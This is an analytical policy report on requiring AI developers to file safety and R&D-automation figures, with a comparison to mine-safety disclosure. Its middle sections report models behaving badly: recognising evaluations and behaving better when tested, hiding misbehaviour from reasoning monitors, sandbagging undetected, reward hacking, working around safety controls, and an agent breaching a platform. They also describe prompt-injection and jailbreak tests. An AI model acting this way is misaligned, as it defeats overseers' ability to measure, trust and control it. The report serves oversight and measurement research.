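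Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, would be a supplement under ARI's rules. Anthropic based the figure on ratings by its own models, and put the share below 1% in February. The rise is so large that some of it is very likely real, but an examiner who reran the ratings would learn only that the models gave the same answers again. To check the 26%, people would have to rate a sample of the same work and agree on what it means to "lead" a project.

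The company's claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September is easier to audit, because software records usually show where code came from. But it is a poor guide to the pace of research. Daily code per engineer had risen more than 45-fold since 2024, but METR, which studied the company for 11 weeks, estimated that the company's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but that difference can't explain so large a gap.

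METR's estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain too. METR drew on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models, none of which a share of computing would include. ARI's filings would give a regulator a more regular record that is easier to check than METR's study, but a regulator that wanted to know how fast AI was improving would still need studies like METR's.

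### The bills in Congress

No federal bill had become law by early December 2026, and no published bill text closely matched ARI's proposed filings. The nearest is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Reps. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. It uses numbers to decide which companies it covers. A "large" developer, for example, has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. Such a developer would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, but it could state them in words rather than numbers, as in California. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed the framework.

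The bill could still lead to the use of quantitative measures in other ways. Private assessors would need a federal licence to judge the very largest developers, and to get one they would have to propose the benchmarks and metrics they planned to use. The Commerce Department could also prescribe formats for reports. Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Applying that test strictly would take something like an estimated probability of catastrophe, but the bill does not require one.

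The bill would also count more incidents than California does, because stolen model weights and loss of control would qualify even if nobody was hurt. The department could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, although ARI's planned reviews of the computing threshold would normally mean lowering it as training becomes more efficient.

Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build new models with little human involvement. That would bring the bill much closer to ARI's plan. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Trahan had released a summary but no bill text.

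Two other proposals rely more on government inspection than on filed figures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim could sue over the harm without showing that any report was false. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An approval system could produce many figures, since officials would have to look at test results, but those figures would be evidence in a particular decision and might not be comparable from one quarter to the next.

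Republican Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. It would have developers report security breaches and other incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026). *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, introduced on 25 June. The department could count the reports, but it could not calculate a failure rate unless developers also reported how much their models were used.

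Narrow definitions can also leave incidents out of a count. Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Their bill would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

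Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord in September under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff rejected self-policing the following month because of "too much profit motive".

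### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress

Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

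Those numbers limit what the government may do but do not specify what a developer must measure, and Anthropic could apparently comply without filing its 26% figure again. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay the evaluators who judge them. ARI would address this problem by passing the fees through a fund run by the regulator and capping the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one developer.

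OpenAI's blueprint from June 2026 puts more weight on liability and rules out a blanket safe harbour for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this provision would give the others force, but notes that OpenAI states it as a single principle with no workable standard. A court would still have to decide whether a developer that accurately reported a poor failure rate had been negligent. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than the new private industry OpenAI envisions.

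### Objections from industry and civil liberties

A developer's strongest practical objection is that the filings would be valuable to steal. A quarterly breakdown of computing by research activity would show competitors or foreign governments which approaches a company was prioritizing. ARI would require security to match the sensitivity of the data, but a single federal office holding every leading developer's breakdown would still be an attractive target. The regulator could reduce the risk by collecting only the percentage of computing used for each activity and leaving the underlying logs with the company, where examiners could inspect them.

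Companies may also fear what a hostile administration would do with truthful figures. ARI writes that the Trump administration is regularly preventing model releases "based on unspecified criteria", and AFP reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Under the blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. This would give developers more protection than they have now, but it would not stop officials from leaking a figure or using it to pressure a company informally.

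The clearest civil-liberties concern about the measures themselves is researchers' privacy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests software that tracks how staff divide their time, including time spent on oversight, and acknowledges the privacy concerns. ARI's two main measures are less intrusive because neither requires a log of each person's day, although a company must record whether somebody reviewed an output. A rule could let developers report totals and give examiners coded identities instead of names.

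ARI's public summaries only partly make up for the secrecy of the filings, since the developer's computing shares in three of the four categories would stay confidential. Publishing those shares a year or two late might be a reasonable compromise, because competitors would learn less from old figures, but outsiders could still check whether the regulator missed a warning.

Much of the opposition to federal bills concerns state law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar complaint about the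 July bill and added that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Under ARI's plan, compliance with a federal duty would replace a state duty only where the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. A state could still require a different safety figure, so companies would get less uniformity than they want.

A mandate also needs enough staff to read the filings. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism of the July bill, and it applies equally to quarterly reports. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. ARI's plan provides for both but would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Its examiners would need funding from the first quarter.

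## How far AI safety test results can be trusted as reported figures

An examiner with the right logs can recompute a developer's share of computing and check it against the filed number. A safety test result needs a further check, because a developer can count every failure correctly and still learn little about how its model will behave in use. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in autumn 2026 contain enough detail to show how wide the gap between test results and behavior in use can be.

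### Three failure rates that look alike

OpenAI published two failure rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. One is for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The other is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an 8.5% success rate for a set of such attacks from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in its coding tool, a failure rate of 9.7%.

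The tests have almost nothing in common, so putting the three numbers side by side could mislead someone into concluding that the two companies' models are about equally safe, with OpenAI slightly ahead.

| | OpenAI, jailbreaks | OpenAI, prompt injection | Anthropic, malicious coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 8.5% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| Test | OpenAI's own set | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | 61 prompts of Anthropic's own |
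| Attempts | One rate for all requests | At least one success in 15 attempts | Average over ten runs of each prompt |
| Safeguards | Probably off, since OpenAI presents the result as a gain in the model itself | On | Extra production safeguards off |
| Denominator | Requests | Attack scenarios | Runs |

Any of these differences can change a figure several times over. Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 4.3% of risky requests about disordered eating. The rate was 0.6% on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions. In OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, which counts failures per query, Astra failed on 0.21% of queries. The Gray Swan figure can also be right, even though it is 40 times higher.

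A failure rate calculated over all runs also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across prompts. Anthropic's 9.7% represents about 59 failures in 610 runs. The same rate could come from occasional failures spread across all 61 prompts, or from six prompts that work against the model almost every time and so give an attacker six reliable methods.

A reported figure sometimes partly reflects a model other than the one it is reported for. When one of Fable 5.1's safeguards blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and Anthropic's prompt-injection tests include that fallback. Including it is the right way to measure a customer's risk, but a regulator learns less about the new model from the result.

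Test scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest scores, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and data. Anthropic attaches similar notes to its results for older models. Quarterly figures would therefore jump for reasons unrelated to safety unless developers ran the old and new tests side by side, much as companies restate earlier accounts when they change an accounting method.

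Prompt injection shows that developers can converge on a common test. In mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested four kinds of use and reported how attacks fared over repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for one kind. Google published no such test for its Gemini models. By September OpenAI had retired its test because recent models scored too close to perfect to be told apart, and had added Gray Swan's benchmark.

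In December Gray Swan launched a public tracker that applies the same tests to many developers' models. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and more than 50% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has only 25 scenarios, so one scenario in which a model always cheated would add four percentage points, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic but far less than the gap between either of them and xAI. Gray Swan says it funds the evaluations itself, though it also works with some of the companies it ranks.

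Even a common test can give a misleading ranking if it uses only one format. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, attacked leading closed models with single messages and then with longer conversations, and the two methods produced different rankings.

### What zero failures can prove

In another September test, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target in the testing system. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that a zero on this test did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. The result would also have a statistical limit even if the test were perfectly realistic.

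Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so at 95% confidence the developer has shown only that the rate is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If customers gave the model 10 million similar tasks a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

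Many published tests are far smaller than 3,000 trials. Anthropic's election test has 300 harmful prompts. Claude Opus 5 handled all of them safely, and Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67%, which is consistent with a single failure. Zero failures in 300 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1%, so the test doesn't show which model is safer. Close scores on larger tests call for the same caution. On the weakened-sandbox test, Help Net Security reports 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, a difference of about four scenarios in 1,800.

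TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have chances to cheat many times a day, so "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions".

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A reader who saw only the 1% figure in a filing would learn little about the risk from a determined attacker.

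Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this arithmetic suggests, and one who keeps repeating a useless trick will do worse. Readers therefore can't reliably convert between per-attempt rates and rates over several attempts. Astra's 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt if every scenario were equally easy to break, but 8.5% per attempt if some scenarios always failed on the first attempt and the others never failed. OpenAI resolves the ambiguity by also charting success within one and ten attempts, and a filing rule could require that.

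Margins of error matter most near a threshold, as with Anthropic's November judgement that Mythos 5.2 fell short of doubling the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card's own estimate was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 recalculations, the estimate was two or more. He argues that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold. A yes-or-no filing would have hidden the roughly one-in-three chance that it had.

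### Accurate figures that still mislead

More trials will not correct the measured failure rate if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 1%. A larger test would narrow the margin of error around 1% but would not bring the estimate closer to 5%.

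In its prospectus, Anthropic called models' ability to recognise evaluations "a significant limitation", and the problem seems to be growing at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But it judged misbehaviour by reading the model's visible reasoning, and it found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what that reasoning revealed. Some of the drop could therefore be due to Astra hiding misbehaviour better.

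The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are generally becoming harder to oversee. It also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the models' reasoning.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have a different bias, because a developer that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities gets a lower, more reassuring score. Anthropic partly guards against this by running some tests on a version of the model with less training to refuse. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at the highest reasoning setting, to find the upper limit, and safety tests at the lowest, which most users get. Both choices make sense, but a reader who didn't know the settings could easily misread the figures.

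Capable testers can get different results for the same model. On OpenAI's own high-level biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor. Of two outside laboratories, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected it was being evaluated and held back. Differences between the tests could explain the pattern just as well, but his suspicion is plausible, since OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could underperform when instructed to without its monitors noticing.

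Tests also go out of date. In experiments published in 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found that the strongest known attack hijacked one AI agent in 11% of attempts, while the best newly written attack succeeded in 81%. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that two of its prompt-injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so good scores did not show resistance to new attacks.

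Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media had a different limitation. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with a danger threshold. The company classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the scores were near the maximum and partly because the targets were simulated by AI. This may be fair, but the test is no longer useful as a warning if a score of 29.5 out of 32 is inconclusive.

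Finally, some evidence emerges only after a figure has been reported. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic repeated its assessment that Fable 5 posed a very low risk from misaligned behaviour. By 1 September it rated the risk from its newest model as low instead of very low, because disclosures of its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that it might discover some capabilities only after they had caused significant incidents.

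Ordinary mistakes also take time to find. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test, and it recorded the correction in a public change log. Heavier liability could discourage such public corrections.

### When the number becomes the target

The best-known study of gaming reported figures comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and then Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons could improve their figures by operating better or by avoiding patients who were sicker than the adjustment accounted for.

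*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states that had report cards with changes in states that did not. It followed both patients who had bypass surgery and everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. The heart attack group shows the overall effect more reliably because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in it.

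After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier before surgery than expected from the trend elsewhere. Surgeons performed more operations, mostly on healthier patients. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them, but costs rose and sicker patients in particular did worse. The researchers concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

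Other studies point the other way. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly New Yorkers fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Selecting healthier patients could also produce that fall, but the same study found no sign that elderly patients had lost access to surgery. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found that New York hospitals with published high death rates later improved. Chen and Meinecke (2012) studied Pennsylvania and found no clear sign of patient selection or better care. The 2003 study also covered only the years up to 1994, so it cannot show whether surgeons and hospitals adapted later. Its warning is plausible, but the extent of gaming is unsettled.

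An AI developer that had to file its failure rate on real requests could lower it by refusing anything borderline, much as a cautious surgeon might turn away risky patients. Biologists and security researchers would then lose a useful tool. A regulator could discourage this by also requiring developers to report the share of harmless requests their models refuse, which both companies already measure on their own tests. It could also copy the heart-attack group by having an outside examiner draw a random sample of all requests, so that the developer would not choose which ones to count.

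### What outsiders can check now

Most of these problems concern what a number means, and it is much easier to check whether the developer calculated it correctly. An auditor could confirm that 1,810 attacks ran with safeguards on, that each scenario allowed 15 attempts, and that 8.5% is the right result, without knowing how the model will fare against next year's attackers. Financial auditors also check whether figures follow the rules without guaranteeing that the business is sound. This comparison is the strongest reply to the claim that no safety metric is ready to be mandated.

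Incident counts, like ARI's computing shares and review rates, suit that kind of audit if the rule defines an incident and requires a denominator. Anthropic wrote that its monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Without the total number of monitored completions, a reader can't tell whether that means ten cases or ten thousand. Regulators could also compare test results with later incident counts, as banks compare their risk forecasts with later losses. If a developer reported almost no rule-breaking in tests and then had twenty incidents in a quarter, a regulator would know to examine the tests.

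Systems for counting AI incidents are limited. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries examined in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

Standard protocols are also feasible. In a competition that Dziemian (2026) describes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models through prompt injection and succeeded against every model. The team that reported the results (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' testing institutes, so rival companies have already taken part in a common test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models.

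CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models in a competition were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A regulator could therefore build a common test from attacks that work on the most robust models and replace some of the attacks every year. It would have to keep the new attacks secret until the test, or developers could train their models on them.

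Outside assessors have gained more access to the companies' own evidence. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

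In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People inside a company can learn things that a reader of a system card cannot, such as whether staff ran a harder test and left out the result. METR's presence at both companies might also help it notice when they use the same word for different measurements. But these agreements are voluntary, and neither company has announced that its assessors will certify particular figures or accept liability for them. An assessor would also need an agreed standard to certify against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and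 suggests that third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### Which figures are ready to require

A regulator could already require figures that an examiner can recompute from records, such as computing shares, review rates, and counts of defined incidents alongside the amount of activity monitored. It could also require results on a common prompt-injection test after one, ten and 100 attempts, with safeguards on and off. For every test a developer publishes, the filing could include the model version, the number of trials and failures, the settings, and who ran it. Liability for carelessness would be reasonable for these items, because the rule would specify how to calculate them.

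Dangerous-capability scores are closer to ready for filing than they look, mainly if the filings are confidential. A regulator can use them to decide where to investigate, and developers could state in advance which score would make them act. Mowshowitz found no such statement in Anthropic's card. It would be premature to set a legal pass mark on tests where models reach near-maximum scores within months.

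Estimates of how often a model will deceive people, sabotage work or escape control in real use are not yet reliable enough to be required in filings, and neither are estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Strict liability for such figures would mostly reward developers that avoided difficult tests. Anthropic could reasonably be required to file 3.1% as the result of its November sandbox test, but nobody yet knows how to use that result to estimate how often Mythos 5.2 breaks rules when customers use it.

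## Mine-safety figures in company reports

Congress has once before required safety counts in securities filings. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. One of the state's senators, Jay Rockefeller, responded by adding Section 1503 to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed that July. The section requires mine owners that report to the SEC to tell investors about violations, penalties and deaths, but its purpose was to protect miners.

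### What mine owners must file

Section 1503 covers every company that files regular reports with the SEC and operates a US mine, directly or through a subsidiary. The SEC's rule, *Mine Safety Disclosure*, adopted in December 2011, does not exempt small or foreign companies. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, identified 151 mine owners subject to Section 1503. Only a third were mainly mining companies. The rest included Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate that owned coal mines through an electricity business.

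Each 10-K and 10-Q must include the counts for every mine, usually as a table in an exhibit. Berkshire's 10-K for 2014, for example, included them for its Bridger underground mine.

| What the company must count | Bridger underground mine, 2014 |
|---|---|
| "Significant and substantial" violations | 47 |
| Orders for not fixing a cited violation in time | 0 |
| Citations and orders for "unwarrantable failure" to follow safety rules | 2 |
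| Flagrant violations | 0 |
| Imminent danger orders | 1 |
| Penalties proposed | $219,000 |
| Mining-related deaths | 0 |
| Legal actions pending at year end | 11 |

Most of these lines record what inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, found or did. Inspectors class a violation as significant and substantial if it is reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness. The company must report every item, however minor it seems to investors. It can note that it is contesting a citation, but it can't leave the citation out, even if MSHA later withdraws it.

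A company must also file an 8-K within four business days when inspectors issue an imminent danger order, which requires it to withdraw miners from a dangerous area until the danger has passed. The filing gives the order's date and type and the mine's name and location. A formal notice that a mine has a pattern of serious violations also requires an 8-K, but Christensen and colleagues found only one such notice among 206 filings. Foreign companies that don't use Form 8-K report these events once a year.

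The SEC decided that the counts in periodic reports are filed, not furnished. Some lawyers had asked the SEC to treat them as furnished, which carries less liability, arguing that Congress did not intend the figures to inform investment decisions. The SEC replied that the statute requires them in reports "filed with the Commission". Section 18 liability therefore applies, the executives' certificates cover the counts, and the counts become part of any registration statement that incorporates the report.

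The SEC also refused to shield companies from Rule 10b-5 claims for failing to file the 8-K. It reserves that protection for events whose importance managers must judge quickly, and they don't need to make that judgment when an inspector orders miners out of a mine.

A company is still unlikely to face much liability for a wrong count. Congress required companies to report these figures whether or not they are material, but investors who sue must prove materiality. Someone suing over a 10-K that listed 46 violations instead of 47 would have to show that the missing one mattered. Mistakes are also easy to spot, because MSHA publishes its own records. Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014) reviewed the SEC's letters to companies since 2010 and found very few about these figures. In one, SEC staff asked why the company's table showed a lower penalty than MSHA's website.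 The company explained that MSHA had assessed the penalty in two parts, in different calendar years.

### Public records that few investors saw

MSHA had been publishing inspections, violations and injuries for every mine since 2000, and it usually posted inspection results within 24 hours. Rockefeller said that companies did not have to disclose their safety records publicly, but Section 1503 mostly required them to repeat in their reports what MSHA already published. That makes it a useful experiment, because any change in the mines probably came from where the figures appeared rather than from new information.

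The original records were hard for investors to use. MSHA's entry for the Jim Bridger mine listed the Bridger Coal Company as the operator. An investor had to find out that PacifiCorp, an electricity company, owned two-thirds of Bridger Coal and that Berkshire owned PacifiCorp, and then do the same for Berkshire's other mines. In 2015 MSHA's website ranked 54,506th among US sites by traffic. Christensen and colleagues also searched company reports from 2009 and found no comprehensive disclosure of safety citations.

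### What changed in the mines

Their study compares mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other US mines from 2002 to 2013. It uses difference-in-differences, which takes the first group's change after the law took effect and subtracts the second group's change over the same period. The method compares each mine with its own past, so permanent differences between mines, such as the extra danger of working underground, don't distort the result.

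Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% in the 2,726 mines covered by Section 1503, relative to the 23,533 other mines in this part of the study.

Injuries fell by 13%, with estimates from 12% to 16% depending on the statistical model. The researchers left out very small mines and counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week. The covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so the fall means roughly one fewer injury a year for every 500 workers. This is stronger evidence of safer mines than the fall in citations, since a company might reduce citations by arguing with inspectors. Section 1503 doesn't require companies to report non-fatal injuries, so they were not simply improving a number that investors would see.

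In coal mines, the only ones with suitable data, tons produced per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to mines the law did not cover. The paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* both give the fall in productivity as 0.9%, but that figure is the extra labour cost as a share of revenue. The researchers assumed that a miner earned $25 an hour and produced four tons an hour, worth $50 a ton. Labour is therefore 12.5% of revenue, and 7.1% of 12.5% is about 0.9%.

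The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also finds fewer citations, fewer injuries and lower productivity.

### Why the location of a number might matter

Christensen and colleagues think the filings made more people aware of unsafe mines. They call SEC forms "effectively the billboards of the financial community", because analysts and reporters routinely read them. Managers might then improve safety to protect the share price or avoid public shame. Managers also have to certify the reports containing the figures, which may draw their attention to a mine they had rarely thought about.

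The researchers could test only the explanation based on investors. Over the two days starting with the filing of an 8-K about an imminent danger order, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% relative to the market. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. The average fall was 0.77% for orders at coal mines, and the fall for orders at other mines was too small to distinguish from zero. Shares fell by 2.02% for a company's first such 8-K and by 0.55% for later ones, which fits with investors learning something from the filings.

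Before the law, the orders appeared only on MSHA's website. The 551 orders the researchers found from those years had no detectable effect on share prices over five trading days. Once companies also had to file an 8-K, shares fell by an average of 0.70% over five trading days.

Even a small fall in share price can cost far more than a fine. For a company worth $5 billion, a 0.41% fall is about $20 million, whereas MSHA proposed $219,000 in penalties for the Bridger mine in all of 2014. But about three-quarters of the companies filed no such 8-K between 2010 and 2014, so most of them faced only the risk of a price fall.

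Mutual funds also cut their holdings, by an extra 0.7% in quarters when MSHA posted an order and by a further 0.9% when the company filed an 8-K as well. Funds that described themselves as socially responsible then sold much more, but they held only about 0.3% of the average company's shares. The researchers accept that the funds' sales were probably too small to explain the price falls, and that they could not measure the effect of managers' concern for their reputations.

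### Other explanations for the safety gains

The study's main problem is timing, because Congress passed Section 1503 in response to the Upper Big Branch disaster, which could have changed mines even without the law. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company, so listed owners may have felt more pressure than private ones from politicians, reporters and their own staff.

Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at the MINER Act, a 2006 safety law that followed two accidents in West Virginia and applied to all mines. News coverage and internet searches about mine safety also jumped then, but mines with listed owners and mines with private owners responded similarly. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, and the results changed little when the researchers compared mines of similar size and type.

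The 2006 test can't rule out every explanation specific to 2010. That April, MSHA began "impact inspections", which concentrated on mines with poor records. Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011, promised in a settlement with federal prosecutors to spend at least $80 million on safety. Alpha was covered by Section 1503 and filed more 8-Ks about danger orders than any other company, so some of the improvement credited to disclosure may have come from the settlement. The 13% estimate seems plausible but somewhat uncertain.

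The number of less serious citations, which companies don't have to report, fell. It should have risen if inspectors had been downgrading serious violations because they were reluctant to write citations that investors would see. The researchers also found no sign that listed companies had sold their most dangerous mines to private owners.

Companies may have hidden injuries, although Section 1503 gave them little new reason to. The injury estimate leaves out minor injuries, which are the easiest to conceal, and misreporting can lead to up to five years in prison. But a company could legally keep an injury out of the count by bringing the miner back on light duties within a week, so the estimate could partly reflect a change in how companies handled injured workers.

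Whether the gains justified the lost coal depends on how one weighs injuries against output, and Christensen and colleagues say they cannot judge whether the law was worthwhile overall. Stricter enforcement offers a rough comparison. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined coal mines after MSHA cited them for flagrant violations, which carried penalties of up to about $220,000 each. Injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Disclosure seems to have reduced injuries less, with a similar loss of output, though mines with flagrant violations probably had more room to improve.

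No one seems to have directly replicated the disclosure study. The closest later work, *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021), followed coal mines as they passed between private and listed owners. Under listed ownership, output per hour rose by 13.2%, but citations for violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths increased sharply. These changes occurred mainly in years when coal prices were falling and managers were under pressure to raise productivity.

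The two studies are compatible, because disclosure could have made listed companies' mines safer than they would otherwise have been but still more dangerous than private ones. However, a company's table would omit many of the low-probability violations that Gilje and Wittry found increased under listed ownership, since a violation is "significant and substantial" only if an injury is reasonably likely.

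### What carries over to AI developers

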